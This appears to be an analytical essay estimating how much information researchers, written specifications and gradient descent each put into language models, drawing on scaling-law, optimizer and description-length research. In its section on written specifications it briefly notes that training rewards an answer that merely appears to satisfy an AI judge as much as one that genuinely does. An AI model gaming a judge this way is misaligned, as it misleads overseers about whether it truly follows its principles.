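The figure of 80% accuracy comes from the DataDecide experiments, where part of the error is random. Magnusson and colleagues found that the scores of billion-weight models trained on the same data could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds. If the noise follows a bell curve and each recipe gets one run, the comparison is right 80% of the time only when the true gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 2.4 points if the standard deviation is 2 points. For much smaller gaps, the comparison is little better than chance.

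Repeating runs reduces this noise but is not always the best use of compute. In the same case, running each recipe three times instead of once raises accuracy from 80% to 93% and the yield from 0.28 to 0.62 bits. Testing three different ideas once each would yield 0.83 bits. A team therefore learns more by testing many ideas once and repeating only the promising or doubtful results.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 attempts by AI agents, running on 18 models, to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after testing them with one seed. The stronger ones repeated borderline tests with three seeds, and ran the eight seeds required for an official record only when they expected to succeed.

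Noise can be much worse in post-training, where researchers often compare models on short mathematics tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated each of nine finished models 20 times, changing only the seed used to generate the answers. The standard deviation of the scores was 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points.

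A better test can supply more bits without more compute. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) divided the spread of scores between models by how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. The higher this ratio was on a test, the more often small models ranked datasets correctly (a correlation of 0.79). Neither the spread nor the fluctuation predicted this by itself. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions on several tests by recording the probability a model gave the right answer, instead of just whether it chose that answer.

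Running more seeds does not fix an unfair comparison. Inventors of new optimizers have often reported that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights. Many earlier papers had compared their optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training twice as fast.

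*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also tuned the optimizers extensively but ranked them differently. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, because some optimizers do better with small batches and others with large ones. If so, both rankings could be right for the training recipes they were based on.

Results can also change with model size. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting from smaller random weights lowered the loss by 0.05 in a model with 100 million weights but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The researchers traced the smaller benefit to two other parts of the architecture and restored the gain by fixing them. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports differences between architectures that were almost invisible at 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens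 but showed up at 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens, so a team that ran only the smaller test would have missed them.

Lourie and colleagues blame much of the unreliability of small experiments on poor tuning. When they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no relation between size and loss. With 256 combinations, they could predict the loss of larger models accurately. They used this approach to settle a question that had once taken the field years to answer: whether a Transformer should apply normalization, which keeps its internal numbers in a steady range, before or after each main calculation. They found that applying it before works better as models grow. A choice between two options provides at most 1 bit, so thorough tuning makes a test more reliable but greatly lowers the number of bits per run.

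Bits can also lose their value when the rest of the recipe changes. In Prime Intellect's experiments, one agent set a record by retuning a setting after the rest of the recipe had changed. Another removed two components that had produced an earlier record, because a new form of normalization had made them useless. A third found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Adding up the bits from separate ablations therefore overstates how much information the final recipe keeps.

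Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an earlier experiment, gives a rough idea of how large the overstatement can be. Two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and the record recipe differs from the starting one by about a dozen choices. If each choice takes 5 to 8 bits to specify, the difference is 60 to 100 bits, or about 0.01 bits per run. Even this estimate is high, because the agents borrowed several of the choices from human competitors. When Prime Intellect required the agents to test only new ideas, they made no progress.

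### A check from description length

Another way to estimate the total is to count the bits needed to write down the recipe that the experiments led to. Arora and Zhang (2021) did this in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* for two programs that recognize objects in photographs. They wanted to know whether years of competition on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled images, had produced recipes that merely happened to suit its test images. There are at most 2ᵏ recipes with a description of k bits, so the shorter the description, the less likely it is that any of them fits the test images by chance. With N test images, the gap between the measured error and the true error is unlikely to be much larger than √(k/N).

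The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who knew everything about the field when ImageNet's test images were chosen but has learned nothing since. The description must allow this expert to train a model that performs as well as the original. It can mention older techniques by name but must explain newer ones in full. Batch normalization, a newer technique that rescales numbers inside the network, takes about 100 bits to explain. The description leaves out the trained weights, because the expert can produce equally good ones by running gradient descent.

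Arora and Zhang counted ordinary English at both 1 bit per character and 10 bits per word, which gives a range for each model. They also calculated how much shorter the description would be if the expert already knew AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

| Image classifier | Expert does not know AlexNet | Expert knows AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 729 to 1,032 bits | 426 to 556 bits |
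| DenseNet-264 | 741 to 980 bits | 362 to 454 bits |

The last column is the most useful here because it measures what a new recipe adds to an older one. Researchers added roughly 360 to 560 bits in the few years between AlexNet and these models. Their experiments selected fewer bits than this, because the description also includes choices they made without testing. But a language model's recipe could take several times as many bits, because it also covers a data mixture and several phases of post-training.

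### Code length as an upper bound

A training program contains nearly every choice in a recipe, so its length gives a loose upper bound on the number of bits researchers select. Nanochat, Karpathy's open code for training and running a small chatbot, has about 8,000 lines (Willison, 2025). At 40 characters per line, that is 320,000 characters, or 2.6 million bits at 8 bits each. Code is repetitive, so compression might reduce it to 1 bit per character, the rate that Arora and Zhang use for English. That would still leave 320,000 bits, hundreds of times the length of their descriptions.

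Most of those bits did not come from selection. Part of the code runs the chatbot's web page. Programmers can also write the same recipe in many ways, with different variable names or function order, and get the same model. Above all, they write most lines because they know what the program has to do, not because an experiment favored one version over another.

Code length can greatly overstate how many bits a search selected. According to Kahn, the agent in Karpathy's automated search worked on 630 lines of code, which would compress to about 25,000 bits by the same method. The search selected at most 130 bits, or about half a percent of that. A leading company's code is orders of magnitude longer, so its length would be an even less useful guide to how many bits its researchers selected.

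### The estimate

A model generation takes about a year, and a leading company may run 10,000 to 100,000 experiments in that time. The number of bits its researchers select depends on how many experiments they run per question and how much they learn from each answer.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments per model generation | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs per separate question | 100 | 10 | 3 |
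| Separate questions | 100 | 3,000 | 33,000 |
| Bits per question | 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| **Bits per model generation** | **100** | **500** | **9,000** |
| **Bits over ten generations** | **1,000** | **5,000** | **90,000** |

The low column describes a company that tests a few questions with two equally likely answers, thoroughly enough to get a full bit from each. This works out to 0.01 bits per run, the same as in the 10,000-run search. In the middle column, one idea in ten helps, tests are right 80% of the time, and researchers test the promising ideas twice. The high column assumes that half of all ideas help and that the company finds 33,000 unrelated questions to ask, which is hard to believe. The true figure is therefore more likely to be in the hundreds or low thousands of bits than near 9,000.

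Byrnes's guess of dozens of bits is just below this range, but he was not counting thousands of small experiments run in parallel.

The totals for ten generations are rougher. They count too many bits for the earliest models, which involved far fewer experiments, and they include many choices that later recipes have replaced. They also leave out designs, such as the Transformer, that other people selected and every company inherits. The middle total of 5,000 bits is about 600 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text.

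By the classic limit, natural selection supplied about 1 bit per human generation, so researchers select hundreds of times as many bits per model generation. But at 1 bit per generation, natural selection supplied about 280,000 bits over the 280,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, 56 times the middle estimate for the researchers' total. The ranges for the two totals overlap, because natural selection's could be anywhere from 28,000 bits to well above 2.8 million, and the researchers' could be as high as 90,000.

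## What researchers contribute by foresight

Researchers run experiments only on changes they consider worth testing. Nobody tries a learning rate of a million, for example, or deletes every third line of the training code. Researchers reject almost every possible recipe without running an experiment, and the estimate of roughly 500 selected bits per model generation does not include these rejections. Evolution does not filter mutations in advance, so all the selection happens afterwards, through survival and reproduction.

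### Bits selected before any test

The share of tested ideas that succeed gives a rough measure of how much sorting happens in thought. Suppose that one random edit to a recipe in a million would improve the model, while one in ten of the ideas that researchers test does. Then for each idea that works,

bits from proposing = log₂(0.1 / 0.000001) = 16.6

bits from testing = log₂(1 / 0.1) = 3.3

Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes 19.9 bits, and foresight supplied 16.6 of them, or five-sixths. The middle estimate for a leading company was 3,000 separate questions per model generation, so about 300 ideas, or one in ten, would help. Foresight would then supply 300 × 16.6, or about 5,000 bits, which is ten times as many as the experiments would supply.

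One in a million is a guess, but the result is fairly insensitive to it because it depends only on the logarithm. One in a thousand gives about 2,000 bits, and one in a billion about 8,000. The definition of a random edit matters more. Changing random characters in the code nearly always breaks it, but moving the learning rate up or down by a tenth might help almost half the time. A researcher's judgment adds very little compared with that second kind of edit.

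### Designing several parts at once

Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* argues that human designers can make things that evolution practically cannot. A gene that gives its carriers 3% more offspring has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone, where N is the population size and s is the advantage. For a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations.

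Mechanisms with several parts take much longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. When only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and a new copy of B has a one in a thousand chance of spreading. A therefore has to become common first through some benefit of its own, because its future usefulness with B can't help it spread now.

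A programmer can write two parts that depend on each other in the same afternoon, along with a hundred others. Yudkowsky adds that people can learn from a single test, find the part causing trouble and decide which changes to try first. His example of a design that evolution seldom reaches is the freely rotating wheel, which by his count has evolved three times. He concedes that biology is still ahead in some ways, since nobody can build a butterfly-sized machine that copies itself.

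The programmer in this example knows what each line of code will do, and that is only partly true of people who train neural networks. They can design the software that coordinates a thousand chips much as Yudkowsky describes, but they can't work out what a model will know by reading its training recipe.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

One result of training is predictable, though, and it is the loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, found that when a team divides its compute well between model size and data, loss falls as a power of compute:

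L ∝ C^(−0.054)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%. Researchers can fit a curve relating loss to compute on small training runs, then use it to predict the loss of a larger run before anyone has trained it. Two of the paper's equations contradict each other far beyond the sizes tested, so Kaplan and colleagues expected the predictions to break down before that point.

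OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss relied on this kind of curve. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company fitted

L(C) = a·C^b + c

to the losses of its small models. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the company spent. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without looking at any results from it, and it proved accurate. Natural selection can do nothing similar, because it favors a gene for what the gene does now and never for where a trend is heading.

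Researchers can predict less far ahead in reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength, but only its strength right after pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a comparable law for reinforcement learning. Using more than 400,000 chip-hours, they found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. For a model with eight billion weights, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Their forecast covered a twofold increase in compute, while OpenAI's covered a 10,000-fold increase.

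### The 2022 correction

Scaling laws can be wrong, and the best-known error was about how to split a compute budget between model size and text. Training compute is about 6 × weights × tokens, so a team can use the same budget to train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large and the text only 1.8 times as long. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

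In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights, to find how model size and the amount of training text should grow with compute. They analyzed the results in three ways and each time found that the two should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. If so, Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights, was four times too large for its compute budget. They tested this prediction with a single large run. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute as Gopher, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Most of the 400 runs were far smaller, and in one of the three analyses the largest compute budget was less than a hundredth of Gopher's. A search using full-sized models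 would have needed several runs as large as Gopher's just to find out whether the best size was larger or smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues were right to correct Kaplan and colleagues, but their explanation of the error was mostly wrong. They blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had planned that decline over 130 billion tokens for every model. When they used a result from partway through training to represent a shorter run, the learning rate was still high, so the model looked worse than it would have if the decline had been planned for the shorter length.

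Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then removed the suspected causes of the discrepancy one at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as Cᵃ, where C is training compute.

| Setup | Exponent a | Growth in best model size for ten times the compute |
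|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Also fit the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

The first row is higher than the published advice because Kaplan and colleagues adjusted their raw result for batch size. The learning-rate decline explains little of the gap, and the last row matches the 2022 result without it.

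Hoffmann and colleagues got the right answer from their measurements, so it held even though their explanation was wrong. Porian and colleagues found the real causes by reasoning. One cause was the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. In the 2020 setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. They noticed that for small models the measured optimal length of training was about the same as the warm-up or shorter, so those models had hardly trained at the full rate. This suggested shortening the warm-up for smaller models, and when they did, the exponent moved as expected.

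Another diagnosis led to a better recipe. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the model's attempts while another updates the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors harm training. The company MiniMax traced the mismatch largely to the model's last layer and had both programs compute that layer at higher precision. When Khatri and colleagues tested the change, the success rate that training was approaching rose from 52% to 61%. Random edits to the code would have been very unlikely to produce this change.

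The corrected scaling law still contains errors. Many teams find the best model size for a given compute budget by fitting a parabola to the losses of their test models and taking the lowest point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives a slightly wrong answer even on perfect data, because the true curve is not a parabola. In the paper's reanalysis of the experiments behind Meta's Llama 3, the method overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60%, and so underestimated the best model size. The mistake wasted an estimated 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million. Such a large error wasted so little compute because loss is very flat near its minimum.

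### Success without an explanation

Much of machine learning has no law that predicts which designs will work. SwiGLU, a gated layer used in most open language models today, was introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). An ordinary Transformer layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and passes the result through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A gated layer computes two such products and multiplies them together. Shazeer compared eight versions of the layer, five of them gated, with the same number of weights. All five gated versions reached a lower loss than the baseline's 1.677, and the best two reached 1.633 and 1.636. The paper attributes their success to "divine benevolence" and offers no explanation for it.

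Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly explained why gating helps by studying very wide two-layer networks. Such a network learns some patterns much faster than others, and the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates, called the condition number, determines how long training takes. With n training examples and inputs of d numbers each, the ratio grows as n/d without gating and as n/d² with it, so the gated network learns faster. In practical models, too, gating mainly sped up training and did little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

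When Ali Rahimi accepted a prize at the field's main conference in 2017, he compared machine learning to alchemy. Researchers have long joked that models are tuned by "graduate student descent". Khatri and colleagues write that reinforcement learning for language models "remains more art than science", and that progress depends on large experiments because nobody can tell beforehand which methods will scale.

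Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI development is a form of natural selection because it meets the three conditions Lewontin set out in 1970: AI systems vary, some do better than others, and successors inherit their features. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that it meets these conditions but reply that a process can do so and still be only marginally Darwinian. Engineers copy ideas from rival companies, redesign whole systems at once, and have some idea of what a change will do. Above all, people decide what counts as success, so even if every new idea were random, researchers would still be selecting for traits they want, as dog breeders do.

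The choice of SwiGLU combined trial and error with foresight. Shazeer had no theory of which of eight layers would work best, and picking one takes 3 bits of information. But the gated versions were all variations on a design that other researchers had published in 2016, rather than random rearrangements of the arithmetic. Informed guesses can still make a model worse. When Narang and colleagues retested such changes, a close relative of SwiGLU lowered the loss, but two other published functions, ELU and SeLU, raised it.

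### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that all creative thought consists of producing variations, testing them against some standard and keeping those that pass. He called the variations "blind", meaning that they are produced without knowing which will succeed. They need not be random. A searchlight that sweeps the sky in a regular pattern is blind in this sense, because the pattern doesn't depend on where the aircraft is. Many of the trials take place in the imagination, where a person can discard a bad idea without suffering its consequences. Campbell knew that experts make good guesses, but held that these guesses rely on knowledge that somebody first gained through blind trials.

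Critics replied that the variation isn't blind. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 1980 that scientists form hypotheses in response to particular problems, so their ideas are biased towards solutions from the start. The psychologist Robert Sternberg similarly described experts' variation as "sighted" in 1998. Dean Simonton, who did most to develop Campbell's theory, came to treat blindness as a matter of degree.

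In machine learning, researchers' proposals succeed more often than random changes, which supports the critics' view that the proposals are not blind. Campbell's account fits better once researchers have narrowed the candidates, since they often can't predict which of the remaining ones will work best. His claim that shortcuts come from earlier blind trials is harder to assess, because he can explain any well-aimed idea this way, and it is difficult to imagine a discovery that would count against him.

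Boudry and Friederich describe a more useful scale, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett devised for human culture. It measures how directed the search is, how top-down the design is, and how well the designers understand it. SwiGLU and the higher-precision last layer both came from directed searches, but the designers understood the last layer well and SwiGLU poorly.

### Written specifications

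Developers also decide some things by writing them down. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. These documents run to tens of thousands of words about how a model should behave, such as when to refuse a request and whose instructions take priority. At 10 bits per word, the higher of the two rates that Arora and Zhang used for English, 25,000 words come to

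25,000 × 10 = 250,000 bits

or about 31 kilobytes. That is 500 times the middle estimate for a generation's experiments, and close to the 280,000 bits that natural selection supplied between the split from chimpanzees and today, by the classic limit.

Most of those bits have no effect on the model, because the same rule can be worded in many ways. A more realistic estimate counts decisions instead. At 20 words per sentence, the document has 1,250 sentences, and if each specifies one of two to 16 possible policies, together they supply between 1,250 and 5,000 bits. Even this may be too high, since a model that learned from human writing would follow some of the rules anyway. An instruction to be polite adds much less information than one about what to do when a user and the company that deployed the model want different things.

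Written principles also don't determine what a model learns, because they affect its weights only through training. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgments become the reward for reinforcement learning. Every step depends on how the models interpret words such as "harm", which they learned mostly in pretraining. Gradient descent then favors whatever gets the reward, and an answer that only seems to the judge to follow the principles gets as much reward as one that does follow them. Rewards for other things, such as passing software tests, change the same weights.

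Even a perfect specification would not guarantee that a trained model always follows it. Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* gives the example of training a network to sort lists of whole numbers. The goal is completely clear, and a computer can generate endless examples with correct answers. But any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and nobody can be sure what the network does beyond those. A programmer builds a sorting program from parts that each have a simple and accurate description, so other people can check that it will always work. Training doesn't need such parts and generally doesn't produce them. So people who write a specification design how the model should behave, but gradient descent builds the mechanism.

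### Where foresight gets its information

Some of researchers' foresight comes from earlier experiments. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of hundreds of runs, and a researcher's hunch may draw on years of failures. Researchers need to keep updating this foresight with new experiments. Flint observes that software teams sometimes plan every component before building anything, and that such plans fail because people can't hold much complexity in their heads and can learn how the materials behave only by building.

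Researchers know some things from mathematics without running experiments. Calculus gives the direction in which to move each weight. A gated layer has three tables of weights instead of two, so Shazeer could calculate that each had to be a third narrower for a fair comparison. The rest of what researchers know without experiments comes from culture, including most of what goes into a specification, such as the principle that lying is usually wrong.

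Whether the research loop should get credit for these bits depends on what the count is meant to measure. If it measures how much people decided about a model, it should include every choice in full, wherever the knowledge came from. A team that takes its learning rate from the Step Law narrows its recipe just as much as if it had run its own search. If the count measures how fast the research loop learns, it should include only new findings, which are the few hundred bits from experiments plus whatever researchers newly worked out by reasoning. Earlier runs already supplied the information in the Step Law, so adding it again for every team that looks it up would count one discovery hundreds of times.

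On a generous count, researchers select perhaps 10,000 bits for a model: about 5,000 in choosing what to test, 500 from the tests and up to 5,000 in the specification. The total for ten generations of models would be less than ten times this, because much of a specification carries over from one model to the next. Natural selection has no foresight, so nearly all the information it adds to a species' genes has to come from which members survived and reproduced.

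## How much information gradient descent writes into a model

Even on a generous count, researchers' choices for a model come to about 10,000 bits, or roughly 200 words of plain text. Gradient descent writes far more into the weights. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from 2022, the usual estimation method gives 11 to 16 gigabytes, though the true figure may be several times lower. Nearly all of this information came from the training text, most of which people wrote.

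### Measuring what a model absorbs

The loss on a token measures how surprising that token was to the model. A better model would avoid some of this loss, but the rest is unavoidable. For example, no amount of training lets a model predict a phone number it has never seen. To find out how much a model has learned, we need to count only the avoidable part.

A method called prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") does this. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same set of pictures. Alice also has labels that identify what each picture shows, and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She could train a network to predict the labels and send him its weights, but for one standard set of 50,000 small photographs, the weights of a good network took more than 428 million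 bits, while the plain labels take 166,000.

Prequential coding sends the labels without sending the weights. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. Alice sends the first few labels in a code that is shorter for labels the network gives a higher probability, so each label takes as many bits as its surprise. Both then train their networks on those labels. The networks stay identical and now predict better, so the next labels take fewer bits. Alice and Bob repeat this until Bob has all the labels and a trained network. Blier and Ollivier calculated that this would take 45,300 bits for the photographs. For a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, it would take 4,100 bits instead of 199,000.

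If Bob had owned the finished network from the start, the labels would have cost him even less. The difference is the information that the trained weights hold about the data:

information absorbed = sum over all tokens of (loss when the token arrived − loss of the finished model on that token)

The amount of information gradient descent writes into a model is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose a model trains on five blocks of 1,000 tokens, with an average loss of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token, and the finished model would average 3 bits on every block. Sending the text takes 26,000 bits using the model as it trains. It would take 15,000 using the finished model, so the weights absorbed the other 11,000.

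Memorizing noise doesn't count as learning on this measure. A large network can memorize random labels perfectly, but this never helps it predict the next new label, so the surprise doesn't fall and the area is zero. The area covers only what training adds to the recipe, because *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the architecture, the optimizer and the method of setting the starting weights as known to both sides in advance.

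Blier and Ollivier suggested that the area measures the contents of the weights, but did not prove it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) has since proved that the area is an upper limit on one kind of description length, which assigns few bits to weights that the training procedure was likely to produce. The measure also ignores what the information is about, so a spelling convention and a law of chemistry count equally if they save the same number of bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) cautions that "information absorbed" refers to better prediction, not to meaning.

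### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, also published a formula for the loss of a model with N weights after D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the surprise that would remain with unlimited weights and text. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of weights, and the third is the penalty for having read a limited amount of text. During a single run the number of weights stays the same, so only the third term changes. The area above the final loss is then

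∫₀ᴰ (B/u^β − B/D^β) du = B · D^(1−β) · β/(1−β)

where u is the number of tokens read so far. The result is in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The published values were B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, and Chinchilla read 1.4 trillion tokens, so

410.7 × (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.72 × 0.28/0.72 = 8.9 × 10¹⁰ nats = 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits

or about 16 gigabytes.

This is only 0.09 bits per token. The same formula gives Chinchilla a final loss of about 2.8 bits per token, so sending its training text to someone who already had the finished model would still take about 490 gigabytes. The weights absorbed about 3% of the total surprise in the text. More than 40% of the area comes from the first tenth of the run, when learning was fastest.

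The published values were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when the formula raises a trillion to that power. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

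| Values used | B | β | Information absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 16 gigabytes |
| The same, without rounding | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 14 gigabytes |
| Refitted in 2024 | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 11 gigabytes |

The new fit is more believable because it implies that the best use of Chinchilla's compute was about 20 tokens per weight, while the published values imply about 70. The team used about 20, and its other two analyses recommended the same. The refitted B is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293. But raising B and β together gives nearly the same curve over the range of the data, so the area is probably less uncertain than B.

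A real run's loss curve also differs from the fitted one. The formula was fitted to the final losses of completed runs. Partway through a long run, the learning rate has not yet come down, so the loss is above the fitted curve and the true area is larger. But some of that extra loss comes from steps that are too big rather than from text the model has yet to learn. The formula also gives an infinite loss at the very start, when a real model is guessing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, guessing evenly gives a loss of 10.4 nats, and capping the curve there removes less than a megabyte.

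The Chinchilla formula is a historical example, because researchers have improved on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed its advice on how to divide compute between weights and text, but *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula. On one collection of training runs, the new formula's error in predicting the effect of more text was less than half that of the Chinchilla formula.

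Newer models are also trained on much more text, but by the two fits, ten times as many tokens give only 4.3 to 5.2 times as much information. If the fits applied to Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, its weights would have absorbed 26 to 43 gigabytes. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a capacity of 2 bits per weight. At that capacity, Olmo 3's weights couldn't plausibly hold so much, so the area probably overstates what they contain.

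### A stricter measure

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, examine this overstatement. They define "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity, as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Imagine every program that could predict the data within a fixed amount of calculation. For each one, add the length of the program to the number of bits needed to write down the data with its help, and choose the program P with the lowest total:

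total = length of P + average of log₂(1 / probability that P gives the data)

The first term is the epiplexity, and the second is the randomness that remains. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as any program can. The sequence 010101… has almost none either, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. Text has a lot, because predicting it well takes a long program.

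Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use trained neural networks instead. Their quick estimate of a network's length is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, and they use scaling laws to derive the same formula as in the Chinchilla example. They call this estimate crude. It subtracts one upper limit from another, and the result need not be an upper limit itself.

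Finzi and colleagues' stricter method trains a "student" model on text generated by a series of "teacher" models. Alice no longer has to send Bob any particular text, since any text typical of the teacher will do. The number of bits she sends depends only on the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's, and the total is the length of an explicit set of instructions for rebuilding the student. The method takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Across the datasets they tested, the area was typically several times larger than the strict estimate, though the order of the datasets was usually much the same by either measure.

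The tests used small models, so the ratio may differ in full-size models. If it is similar, Chinchilla absorbed a few gigabytes rather than 11 to 16.

Epiplexity also depends heavily on the kind of data. With the constants Finzi and colleagues list, the formula gives about 11 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of text, but only 0.2 to 0.6 gigabytes for as many tokens of unprocessed images. Most of the information in an image is the exact brightness of each pixel, which is largely noise. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this difference is why pretraining on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than pretraining on images does. They add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

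### At most one bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning supplies much less information. In policy gradient methods, a common type, the update to the weights after each attempt is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the one that would make the attempt more likely, and gradient descent can calculate it without knowing whether the attempt was any good. The number, called the advantage, measures how much better the attempt did than the model's average. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so Thinking Machines argues that an update can't contain more information about the task than the advantage does. If a checker only passes or fails each attempt, that is at most 1 bit.

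A pass/fail result usually carries less than one bit. If the model passes 10% of the time, the result carries 0.47 bits on average, by the same entropy formula as for ablations. If the model always passes or always fails, the result carries no information.

In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts, which comes to at most 0.7 megabytes. The lower estimate for Chinchilla's pretraining is about 16,000 times larger.

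*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning supply per token. In pretraining, each token can supply up to log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size, or 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. In reinforcement learning, a single attempt can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long and supply only one bit. But the pretraining figure is a maximum that real text never approaches, because most of the information in text is either noise or something the model can already predict. By the estimates above, Chinchilla learned an average of 0.06 to 0.09 bits per token. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of text supply 6,000 to 9,000 bits, far below the maximum of 1.7 million, while a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length supplies at most 1 bit.

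If rewards supply so few bits, a model should need little room to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the smallest version worked as well as training every weight. It had 3 million added weights, nearly ten times the number of bits in the rewards. When the company instead fine-tuned models on large sets of example answers, small versions fell behind as they ran out of room.

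Morris and colleagues, who raised a model's score on word problems by training only 13 added numbers, also tested harder mathematics. Training 196 added numbers, which take up 3,136 bits, raised a model's average score on six tests from 40.3% to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion weights instead raised it to 55.2%. Larger models needed fewer added numbers to get most of the benefit.

As with the 13 numbers, pretraining had probably supplied most of the mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the style of the answers, such as by making them longer, which is known to help. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many added numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well, though Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The experiments covered only mathematics, so learning an unfamiliar subject from rewards might take many more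 bits.

Thinking Machines notes that the 1-bit limit may apply only to policy gradient methods that use a single reward at the end. A checker that gives one of 16 grades could supply up to 4 bits. A learner that also has to predict how its surroundings will respond could get much more information from each attempt.

### Where the information comes from

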